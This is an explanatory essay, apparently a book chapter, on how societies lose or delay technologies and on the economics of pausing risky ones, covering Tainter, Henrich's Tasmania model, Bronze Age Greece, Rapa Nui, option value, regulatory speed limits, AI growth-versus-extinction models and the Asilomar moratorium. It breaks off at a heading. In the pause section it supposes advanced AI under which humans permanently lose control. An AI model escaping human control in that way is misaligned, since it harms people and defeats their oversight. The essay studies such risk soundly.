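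Scarcity can delay some technologies and bring others forward. Which effect is stronger depends on whether engineers lower the cost of extraction faster than depletion raises it, and on whether anyone has to pay for the scarce resource. Makers of CFCs paid nothing for the ozone they destroyed, so its loss did not raise prices. A high price also does little to encourage new technology in a society too poor to run the experiments.

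### Tainter's theory of collapse

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that falling returns eventually affect almost everything a society does to solve its problems, not just mining. People meet a threat or a shortage by adding officials, soldiers, specialists and rules, and somebody has to pay for them. The first additions do a lot of good. An office that coordinates irrigation for fifty villages might double the harvest, but doubling its staff will not double the harvest again.

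Tainter expects each increase in a society's complexity to add less benefit than the last, while the resources needed per person keep rising. A very complex society uses nearly all its resources to maintain itself and has few reserves, so a bad harvest or an invasion it would once have survived can make it collapse. He defines collapse as a rapid, substantial loss of complexity, and he thinks farmers may be better off afterward because they no longer have to support the state.

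Rome is his main example. Conquest paid well at first. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of Macedon and stopped collecting the direct tax on their own citizens. Once they had run out of rich neighbours to conquer, they still had a long frontier to defend. Emperors covered the cost by putting less silver in the coins, which went from nearly pure silver under Augustus to less than 5% silver by about AD 270. Later emperors enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and raised taxes until some farmers abandoned their land.

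Tainter later applied the argument to invention in *Complexity and the Productivity of Innovation* (2010), written with Deborah Strumsky and José Lobo. They reported that American patents per inventor fell by more than a fifth between 1974 and 2005, while teams grew larger. Patents are a rough measure of invention, since some are worth far more than others. But if each advance does take more people than the last, technological progress could slow long before a society collapses.

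The Roman example is awkward because only half the empire fell. The eastern half had much the same laws, taxes and bureaucracy and lasted another thousand years. Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) puts more weight on the invasions of the fifth century, which hit the west much harder. Tainter can reply that the east was richer and so had more in reserve, but then wealth and geography explain much of the difference. *Questioning Collapse* (2009), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, objects to the whole category of collapse, arguing that societies usually adapt and that outsiders mistake the end of a dynasty for the end of a people.

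The theory is also hard to test. Nobody has a good measure of complexity or its benefits, so historians tend to identify falling returns only after they know that a society collapsed. The theory may help explain why a shock does more damage at one time than at another, but it does not predict when a collapse will come or which techniques people will forget.

### How a population can lose a skill

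Organisations lose techniques even in rich countries at peace. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, which it had made in the 1980s, to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads. The agency in charge had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left, according to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old method, but the product still came out wrong. They eventually found that the original material had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients. Modern purification removed the impurity, and the original workers had never known it mattered.

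The anthropologist Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed a way for a whole population to lose a skill gradually, with no single break. Suppose that *N* people learn to make a tool, and that each of them copies the best toolmaker of the previous generation. Copying is difficult, so the most common result falls short of the original by an amount α. Results also vary, by an amount that β measures, and a few pupils do better than their teacher through luck or experiment. Average skill then changes each generation by

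change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where ln *N* is the natural logarithm of *N*, which goes up by one whenever *N* grows about 2.7 times.

Henrich derives the formula by assuming that pupils' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. The best of *N* people is then, on average, β ln *N* above the group's average. The next generation copies that person and ends up, on average, α − 0.577β below them. (The 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the shape of the curve.) Subtracting this drop from the best person's lead gives the change in average skill.

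Setting the change to zero gives the number of learners needed to keep a skill, *N** = e^(α/β − 0.577). The ratio α/β therefore measures how hard a skill is to pass on. Here is what the formula gives for three such skills, with changes in units of β:

| α/β | Learners needed to keep the skill | Change per generation with 800 learners | Change per generation with 5,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
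| 7 | about 616 | +0.26 | +2.09 |
| 8 | about 1,674 | −0.74 | +1.09 |
| 9 | about 4,550 | −1.74 | +0.09 |

In the model, a population of 5,000 learners can maintain three skills of differing difficulty. If the population falls to 800, people keep improving at the easiest skill but get steadily worse at the other two. The model therefore predicts that a shrinking or newly isolated population will lose its most difficult techniques and keep the simple ones.

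### The argument over Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the loss of technical knowledge in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas covered the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Around 4,000 people lived on the island when Europeans arrived. Henrich excluded children, older people and whichever sex did not practise a given craft, which left about 800 learners.

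The Tasmanians of that time had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs, spear-throwers and sewn canoes. Archaeologists have found some signs of actual loss. At Rocky Cape, in the north-west, people 7,000 years ago left one bone tool for every three stone ones. Three thousand years later the ratio was one to fifteen, and by about 3,500 years ago the bone tools had disappeared. Fish bones disappeared from sites all over the island at around the same time. Stone tools, which Henrich considers easier to learn to make, became slightly finer.

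Dwight Read (2006), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, answered that the Tasmanians had the tools they needed. Skills take time to learn, so people may sensibly drop one when they change how they get their food. Henrich's best reply is to compare Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. Its people also hunted seals and birds, in a similar but colder maritime climate, yet they used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. Unlike the Tasmanians, they had stayed in contact with the mainland.

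Henrich (2006), in *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models*, measured the gap by adding up the parts in the most complex piece of food-getting equipment in each of four categories. Tasmania scored 7, against 27.4 predicted from its climate and the pattern among other foraging peoples. The Tiwi, who lived on islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland, scored 6 against a predicted 14.6. But the Andaman Islanders, in the Bay of Bengal, scored higher than predicted. Henrich suggested that they might have had contact with Asia, but admitted that the evidence was slight.

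Read also thought the model needed unrealistic values of α and β. Henrich replied with the example of an archery grandmaster who scores 150 and trains 1,000 novices, most of whom then score between 20 and 40. He set α at 120 and β at 20, a ratio of 6. By his formula, the best of the 1,000 pupils should score about 180 and beat the grandmaster. If the class shrank to ten, the best pupil should score about 88, and the next class would have to learn from that person.

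The model is most open to doubt in its reliance on extreme skill. The example needs a pupil who scores 180 when the typical classmate scores 30, and the model gets one from the long tail of the Gumbel curve. In *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution*, Read and Andersson call the skill levels that the model requires implausibly high. In *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, Read accepts the mathematics but rejects its application to hunter-gatherers, whose tools do not become more complex as their populations grow.

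Vaesen, Collard and colleagues made a more damaging criticism in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They wrote that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians definitely stopped making. The other missing tools may never have existed on the island, a possibility Henrich had allowed for. Bone points were also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, which are both harder. If isolation had destroyed the most difficult skills first, Tasmanians should have lost the canoes before the bone points. It is even uncertain whether they had once fished. Another archaeologist has suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, although people kept hunting seals after the fish bones stopped appearing.

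Vaesen and colleagues also questioned the assumption about who learns from whom. In small societies, children learn many crafts from their parents, and if they learn only from their parents, population size makes no difference. Henrich had already worked out the case in which a fraction *p* of learners copy the best practitioner and the rest copy their parents. The formula becomes *p*[−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)], so the change is slower, but the number of learners needed stays the same for any *p* above zero. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* cites evidence that people learn first from their parents and switch later if they see somebody better, as Aka foragers in central Africa do when they learn from great hunters.

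Comparisons between societies have not settled the matter. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that weighed population size against at least one rival explanation, such as the risk of running short of food. Only two supported an effect of population. Mark Collard, one of the critics, had himself reported with Ruttle and colleagues, in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), that larger populations had more varied and more complex toolkits in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups. Henrich and colleagues object that most of the negative studies used census figures for peoples who share ideas with their neighbours, when the theory concerns everyone who exchanges information. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody knows how many people exchanged information in prehistory. *Effective population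 size for culturally evolving traits* also shows that only some kinds of exchange between groups raise the effective number of learners, so researchers cannot simply add the neighbours to the population count.

Laboratory experiments have also produced conflicting results. Henrich and colleagues point to several in which larger groups kept or improved skills that smaller ones lost. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay, De Kleine and colleagues had successive groups of people build paper planes, and the smaller groups improved the most.

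Henrich and colleagues deferred the Tasmanian case to a separate paper and wrote that little depended on it. As things stand, the case is a poor demonstration of the model because the only technique the islanders certainly gave up was easy. The model is more convincing as a warning about very difficult skills that few people learn, and making Fogbank fits that description better than making bone points.

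### Greece after 1200 BC

*Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* models a population that divides its knowledge among guilds. The population can know more overall, but each technique is easier to lose because fewer people carry it on.

The scribes of Bronze Age Greece were a guild of this kind. From about 1400 BC, officials in the palaces of Crete and the Greek mainland kept accounts on clay tablets in Linear B, a script with nearly 90 signs for syllables and many more for goods. Scholars have identified only about a hundred scribes, by their handwriting, at Knossos and Pylos, the two best-documented palaces. The scribes recorded taxes, stores and flocks of sheep, and no letters or poems in the script have turned up.

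Around 1200 BC the palaces of mainland Greece burned, for reasons historians still dispute, and writing disappeared from Greece for roughly four centuries. This is probably the clearest case of a society losing a major technique. The scribes had worked for the palaces, keeping records such as inventories of sheep, and once the palaces were gone nobody needed those records. Henrich's mechanism, in which skills decline over many generations, had little to do with the loss.

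The loss was also local, since people on Cyprus went on writing in a related script. When the Greeks began writing again, in about 800 BC or soon after, they adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians. With around two dozen letters, it was much easier to learn than Linear B, and ordinary people soon used it to scratch their names and jokes on cups. If the palaces had survived, the Greeks might have kept a script that only accountants could read. So although the gap in writing lasted four centuries, the collapse may have delayed widespread literacy by much less, or not at all.

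Other techniques advanced in the same period. Greek smiths took up iron in the eleventh century BC. The archaeologist Anthony Snodgrass proposed that they turned to iron because the collapse of trade had cut off the tin they needed for bronze. That would be a case of induced innovation during a dark age. Later studies have cast doubt on the shortage, since bronze objects of the time still contain plenty of tin.

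### Rome and the Greenland ice

Greenland's ice holds a continuous record of Roman lead emissions. Roman smelters got much of their silver from lead ore, and some of the fumes drifted as far as Greenland and fell with the snow. Joseph McConnell and colleagues (2018), in *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice*, measured the lead in ice from 1100 BC to AD 800 in enough detail to track it from year to year. Emissions rose as the Phoenicians, the Carthaginians and then the Romans expanded their mines in Spain, and they peaked under the early empire. They fell sharply with the Antonine plague, which began in AD 165, and again with another plague in the third century, then stayed low for more than 500 years.

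This is good evidence of a long economic decline, but it measures how much metal people smelted, not what they knew. Emissions would also fall if miners died, the best seams ran out or the state wanted less silver for its coins. The sharpest drop came three centuries before the last western emperor lost his throne, which makes it hard to blame on the fall of the empire.

Buildings and pots are better evidence of lost techniques. In Britain, after Roman rule ended in the early fifth century, people stopped making wheel-thrown pottery and roof tiles and stopped building in mortared stone. Western Europeans largely stopped using concrete that sets under water, and the engineer John Smeaton had to work out the principle again in the 1750s while planning a lighthouse. But builders in Constantinople built the enormous dome of Hagia Sophia in the 530s, and watermills became more common in the west,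 with more than 5,000 in England by 1086. The losses were therefore severe in some provinces and for some crafts, but their effect on technology as a whole is much less certain.

### Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, has long been the standard warning about a society that destroys itself. In Jared Diamond's account in *Collapse* (2005), the islanders cut down their forests, partly to move their giant statues, and then starved and fought until most had died. Some writers estimate that the population peaked at 15,000.

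Genetic evidence now counts against this. *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (2024) describes the DNA of islanders who lived in the 1800s and had no European ancestors. When a population shrinks drastically, it loses much of its genetic variety, and the loss can be detected in the DNA of the survivors' descendants. The study found no evidence of a collapse in the 1600s. In a separate study the same year, Dylan Davis and colleagues mapped the island's stone-covered gardens from satellite images. They found far less farmland than earlier estimates, enough for perhaps 3,000 to 4,000 people. That is close to the number that the first European visitors reported, so the population may never have reached 15,000.

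Easter Island did lose its trees, though rats that came with the settlers probably contributed by eating the seeds. The islanders also lost important knowledge, but later and for a different reason. Peruvian slave raiders carried off a large part of the population in 1862 and 1863, and smallpox followed. By 1877 only about 110 people remained. The raids and the epidemic apparently killed everyone who could read rongorongo, the island's carved signs, and nobody has deciphered them since.

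### Whether industry would recover after a modern collapse

The Greeks could borrow an alphabet because their neighbours still had one. After a worldwide catastrophe, such as a large nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, there might be no society that still had the lost knowledge.

Many people would probably survive. Even if a disaster killed 99% of humanity, about 80 million would remain, far more than were alive when farming began. Henrich's formula gives a rough idea of what they might forget. Cutting the number of learners by a factor of 100 lowers the change in skill per generation by β ln 100, or about 4.6β, so people would start to lose any technique they had been improving by less than that each generation. The hardest and most specialised techniques, such as making advanced computer chips, would go first. (A war could set AI back by destroying a few chip factories even if the rest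 of the economy survived.) But the formula describes people who learn by watching one another. Survivors could also take machines apart to see how they worked, and they would have libraries, though Fogbank is a reason not to rely too heavily on written instructions.

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that recovery from collapse is very likely. Survivors would keep domesticated crops and animals, which took people thousands of years to breed. They would find enormous amounts of refined metal in the ruins. They would also know that engines, vaccines and electric power are possible, which their ancestors had to discover.

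History is only partly reassuring about whether people would regain lost technology. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, so people would very probably invent it again if they lost it. Industrialisation began once, in Britain, and spread so fast that no other region had the chance to industrialise independently. Nobody can tell from a single case whether industrialisation was likely or a fluke.

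Much of the disagreement concerns coal. The historian E. A. Wrigley calculated that replacing the coal Britain burned would have required woodland covering about 35% of its land in 1800 and 150% in 1850. If the Industrial Revolution depended on that energy, it may have been the planet's only chance to industrialize, because people have already burned the coal that was easiest to mine.

Other economic historians think coal mattered less. As late as 1830, British industry got about as much power from water as from steam. Gregory Clark and David Jacks (2007), in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1700–1869*, concluded that owning coal reserves had added very little to English incomes, partly because the country could have imported fuel. Survivors of a collapse could not import fuel if they had no one to trade with. Lewis Dartnell, a scientist who has written a guide to rebuilding civilisation,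 considers a second industrialisation without coal possible but much harder. In his essay *Out of the Ashes* (2015), he points to Brazil, where companies still make iron with charcoal from plantations.

A good deal of coal also remains. The world now mines about 9 billion tonnes a year, while Britain mined about 15 million in 1800, so one year's output today would have supplied the Britain of 1800 for some 600 years. Early industry could therefore run on deposits that a modern company would consider trivial. But much of the remaining coal is deep underground, and open pits flood when the pumps stop, so survivors might not be able to reach it. People with hand tools could still mine some seams near the surface, though perhaps not near where they lived.

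MacAskill puts the chance of recovery above 95% today, and below 90% if people first burn the fossil fuels that are easy to reach. These are one person's judgements, and there is no record of past recoveries to check them against. The estimates matter because philosophers count a collapse with no recovery as an existential risk, even if some people survive. They don't cover how long a recovery would take. About 5,000 years passed between the first cities and the steam engine. People with books, seeds and scrap metal should need much less time, but nobody can reliably tell whether they would need 100 years or 1,000.

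## When waiting is worth its cost

People cannot learn from a mistake that ends civilisation, which is the usual reason for holding back a technology before it has done any harm. Economists worked out the basic argument in the 1970s for milder cases. A government that delays building a dam can still build it later, but once it has flooded the valley, it cannot get the valley back if it decides that the valley was worth more than the electricity. The *option value of waiting* is the gain from postponing an irreversible step until people know more.

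### A worked example

Suppose a new technology is worth 100 to society if it is safe and −200 if it is dangerous. It has a 70% chance of being safe, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Deploying it now is worth

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10

Now suppose a year of study would show whether the technology is safe, and society would deploy it only if it was. If a benefit that arrives a year late counts for 10% less, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 100, or 63.

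The study might also fail. Let *q* be the chance that it gives the answer, and suppose that otherwise society goes ahead anyway a year later. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × [70*q* + 10(1 − *q*)] = 9 + 54*q*

This is more than 10 when *q* exceeds 1/54, or about 1.9%. The threshold is low because delaying a gamble worth 10 by a year reduces its value by only 1, while a clear answer removes a 30% chance of losing 200.

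The same arithmetic can justify a very long delay. If the first year brings no answer, society faces the same choice and should wait again. With *q* at 2% a year, the average wait for an answer is 50 years.

The case for waiting also depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can withdraw the technology. If withdrawing it limited the loss to 20, deploying now would be worth 64, slightly more than waiting a year for a definite answer.

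Some knowledge comes only from use. Doctors discover many rare side effects only after a large number of patients have taken a drug, so delaying its sale by a year would not reveal them. In the example, *q* would be zero and waiting would be worth 9.

People may also lose more than 10% of the benefit by waiting. A crop that prevents blindness comes too late for children who go blind during the delay. If *q* is 10%, waiting is worth 14.4 when a year's delay loses 10% of the benefit. If the delay lost 40%, waiting would be worth only 9.6, and society should deploy at once.

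Rivals can weaken the case for waiting much more. Suppose a rival that deploys first keeps all the benefits, while everyone suffers the harm. A country that waited while its rival deployed would gain nothing if the technology was safe and lose 200 if it was dangerous, an expected loss of 60, or 54 after the discount. Even if a year of study were certain to show whether the technology was safe, waiting would be better only if the chance of the rival deploying was below about 45%. If the study had a 10% chance of success, that limit would fall to about 6%.

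### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

The example has only two choices, but a company can usually introduce a technology in steps and learn from each one. The MIT economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo model this in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm learns by doing when it develops or deploys the technology on a larger scale, and by waiting when it keeps the scale fixed and lets time pass. Learning by doing is risky because the firm can never reduce the scale again, while learning by waiting is safe but postpones the benefits. Sometimes the firm needs both, since a side effect might appear only after many people have used a product for several years.

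The technology is either good or bad, and nobody knows which. As its scale grows, society gains more if it is good and loses more if it is bad. The firm agrees with society about which outcomes are good but gives more weight to the gains, or less to the harms. For example, it might bear only half the harm. If the technology in the worked example had a 60% chance of being safe, society would expect to lose 20 by deploying it, while such a firm would expect to gain 20.

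A regulator could tax the firm or restrict it. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps the scale the firm may reach by each date. The firm pays nothing at or below the cap and may not go above it. The regulator bases the cap on how fast it would expand the technology if it ran the project itself with only the information it has. It raises the cap as good news arrives and holds it constant after bad news.

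Their first theorem is that no other policy guarantees society a better result than the speed limit, whatever extra information the firm has and however strongly it favours gains over harms. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, society can do no better than the regulator's own plan, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The harder part of the proof is to show that the speed limit never delivers less than that plan. A firm may choose to go slower than the limit because it has seen bad news or wants to see what the next year brings. Since the firm is keener on the gamble than society is, society also benefits whenever the firm prefers to hold back.

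The second theorem concerns whether the regulator would stick to its policy. Some other policies offer the same guarantee as the speed limit, such as the same cap with a reward for reaching it. But the regulator would later want to drop the reward, because a firm with bad news would be more willing to stop early without it. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only policy that offers the guarantee and never gives the regulator such a reason to change it.

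Neither theorem shows that any particular technology needs slowing. The right cap might be so high that no firm ever reaches it. The theorems also concern the worst case, so a well-designed tax could do better on average if the regulator knew a lot about the firm. And they assume a regulator that wants what society wants and has sound beliefs, so their guarantee doesn't cover a cap based on mistaken beliefs.

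The model has only one firm, so it doesn't cover races between firms. It also leaves out firms that are too cautious, such as a drug company that would take the blame for a failed trial but earn little from a faster vaccine. A cap cannot make such a firm speed up. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them. They add that their results still hold if waiting gives people time to make a dangerous technology safe, as well as time to find out whether it is dangerous.

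Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, also at MIT, reach a similar conclusion about gradual adoption by a different argument. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) describes an economy with many industries, each of which can switch to a more productive but possibly harmful technology. Society learns about the danger over time. The best policy in this economy is to adopt slowly at first and then usually faster and faster, because years without a disaster make one seem less likely.

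Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a faster-improving technology should sometimes be adopted more slowly, when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. The benefit of adopting it this year depends on how productive it is now, but a disaster would come later, when the technology is more productive and could do more harm. Firms that don't bear all of the damage adopt too quickly, and a rule that treats every industry alike helps but generally does not fix the problem. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman tentatively favour a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular industries.

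Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that society in this model learns by waiting rather than by using the technology, which is the main assumption here. If most of the evidence came from use, slow adoption would also slow learning, and the case for adopting slowly would be weaker.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. In the simplest model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run the AI before switching it off for good. A year of life is initially worth six times what a person consumes in a year.

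The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, however rich people already are. Expected welfare is then

e^(−0.01*T*) × (6 + 0.1*T*)

where the first part is the chance of surviving and the second is welfare if people do survive. The best choice of *T* is 40 years. Consumption grows about 55-fold, and there is a 33% chance that everybody dies.

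When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much welfare as the one before. Welfare starts at 6 as before, but no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. In this case, society should accept a 4% risk of extinction and switch the AI off after about four and a half years. If the AI carried a 2% yearly risk instead of 1%, society should never switch it on, for either value of γ.

When Jones also allows AI to reduce ordinary deaths, people should accept a much higher total risk, because they do not tire of extra years as quickly as of extra goods. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model so that society can pause to make AI safer. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden found that pausing was the best choice in some cases where his original results had not shown this.

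Jones's simple model assumes that the world is safe once the AI is off. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner reject that assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They argue that people already live with dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, and that stopping progress would leave them exposed to those dangers indefinitely. A risk of 0.1% a year amounts to a 63% chance of catastrophe over a thousand years.

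They call danger that depends on the current level of technology *state risk*. Let δ(*A*) be the yearly risk at technology level *A*. The total risk a society runs on its way through all the levels is

∫ δ(*A*) ÷ (speed of progress at *A*) d*A*

and its chance of surviving is e raised to minus that total. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the risk run there. Faster progress may raise the danger next year by bringing risky inventions forward, but it cannot raise the total. If the yearly risk never falls, or falls too slowly, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A temporary burst of speed would not change that, but permanently faster progress sometimes could, by making the total finite.

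Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the future should eventually be safer because safety is a luxury. A poor society gains a lot from each new technology and accepts the danger, while a rich one has less use for extra goods and more to lose, so it spends more on protection. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls. They call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality does the same as a country develops. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, meaning that extra wealth quickly loses its value. Their argument for growth therefore rests on the same assumption that makes Jones cautious about running AI.

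The benefit of speed is modest in the paper's own illustration. With a yearly risk of 0.1% today, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival, and jumping ahead ten years raises this by about 0.7 percentage points.

The argument also applies only when every technology that affects the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample: if dangerous technology accelerates while protective measures improve on a fixed schedule, the chance of survival can fall to zero. So the model is a reason not to slow progress in general, but governments can't use it to decide whether to slow one dangerous technology while the defences against it catch up.

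It also does not cover the danger that comes from the act of inventing, called *transition risk*. If each new technology carries a risk like one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, inventing it sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, and stopping invention reduces it. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Growth could still be too fast.

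The Kuznets curve also depends on decision-makers spending society's growing wealth on safety. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected to an early draft in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019). He argued that rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however much they consume.

### What a month's pause buys

Slowing one technology makes more sense if people use the time to make it safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives an exact condition for this, using a model of a company that is developing advanced AI. Let *m* be the fraction by which a month of safety research reduces all later danger, *H* the total danger still ahead, and *w* the danger of spending another month with the current AI. A short pause lowers the overall risk if

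*mH* > *w*

In Gan's main scenario, the company goes from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. A 12-month pause at the start would lower that chance to 40%. If the company also switched the computers it had used to improve its AI to safety research, the chance would fall to 15%.

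Pausing late helps less. By month 16, an ordinary pause increases the risk, because the existing AI is already dangerous and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. But if stronger AI tripled the productivity of safety research, and half of the early findings became obsolete, the best time to start the 12-month pause would be after about nine months.

Gan assumes that if a competitor needs a year to catch up, the company can wait a year at most. Waiting also hurts customers. One policy in the model cuts the risk to 2% but leaves them without service for 30 months.

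All these figures depend on how much a month of research improves safety, which nobody has measured. Gan fitted the model to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the research achieves nothing, *m* is zero and a pause only adds another month of danger.

### Counting future lives and present ones

Philosophers have put the loss from delay far higher than economists do. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live around the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. With about 10^13 stars and 10 billion people around each, the total is 10^23. If each person lives for about a century, every second of delay in settling those stars loses more than 10 trillion lives. Counting minds that run on computers raises the loss to about 10^29 lives a second.

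Bostrom concluded that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety ahead of speed whenever the two conflict, even though his argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of 10 million years would lose less than 1% of the available time, while extinction would lose all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

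The conclusion holds only if future people count as much as present ones and humanity lasts an extremely long time after the danger has passed. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the second assumption because it seems very unlikely that anything people do today could keep the risk tiny for that long.

If every century carries a 10% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to survive nine more centuries. Cutting this century's risk to 9% raises that to 9.1, a gain of ten years. The one-point reduction is then worth a delay of about ten years, rather than 10 million.

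Bostrom also noted in 2003 that the answer changes for someone who cares about people who already exist, since they may die of old age before the benefits arrive. Bostrom (2026) returns to this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and extend this to 1,400 years. If a superintelligence would kill everyone with probability *x*, launching it increases life expectancy whenever 1,400(1 − *x*) is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

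Launching at once may still be a mistake if the risk is falling. Let *r* be the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, *m*₀ the current yearly death rate of 2.5%, and *m*₁ the death rate after a successful launch, about 0.07%. People should wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, this comes to about 19%. Bostrom's formula gives the following waits:

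| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety work is fairly slow. If the work is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, most people now alive would die before it made much difference.

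The result depends on superintelligence giving people very long or much better lives. Old and sick people have the most to gain from an early launch, while young, healthy people can wait longer. Bostrom rejects the view that a life is complete at about 70, which would favour significantly longer delays. He thinks safety research would go fastest once researchers had the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years, depending on how it performs in tests, before putting it into full use.

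In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's own claim is narrower. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view.

The length of the wait depends heavily on that choice. In the same formula, someone who cares only about humanity's survival should replace the 2.5% yearly death rate with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that is 0.1%, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, and safety work again cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, the launch should wait until the AI risk is below 1%, instead of 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, the wait would be about 38 years instead of nine.

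This difference could matter if those who control the technology care mostly about themselves. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), an earlier analysis of the same choice, warns that selfish people should be willing to take bigger risks than would be best for humanity. Better safety techniques might then fail to reduce the danger, because these people could respond by launching sooner.

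## Moratoria adopted or proposed for fear of catastrophe

Fear of a catastrophe that has not happened has several times stopped particular experiments, though not whole fields, and mostly for short periods. The clearest cases come from biology, where a single mistake could release an organism that spreads by itself. People who want to slow AI often cite these cases as precedents. How well the precedents apply to AI depends on how many people had to agree to each halt and how much those people gave up.

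### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and another biologist asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg put off the experiment. Two years later other researchers in California found an easy way to move genes into bacteria, and many laboratories wanted to try it.

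In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. No law backed the request, but scientists appear to have complied.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules graded by risk. The least risky experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice. Riskier ones needed sealed cabinets or special rooms, and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens, remained prohibited.

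The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the American research, made similar rules a condition of its grants in June 1976. It began relaxing them in 1979, as evidence grew that the work was less dangerous than people had feared, and by 1982 it had exempted most experiments.

The rules probably slowed research more than the pause did, but human insulin, the best-known product of the new method, still arrived quickly. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a high-containment laboratory in England, where it failed. The company Genentech built the gene chemically, which let it avoid the strictest rules, and had bacteria making human insulin that same year. American regulators approved the drug in 1982.

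The Asilomar pause needed the agreement of perhaps a few hundred scientists, most of whom depended on a handful of public funders. In *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, a book excerpt published by Metro Silicon Valley, the novelist David Brin calls it a pause that worked once, when the field's important players were few and knew one another. They also had nothing to sell yet. The pause was still a real case of restraint, because the experiments were feasible and the scientists who gave them up badly wanted to do them.

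### Gain-of-function research

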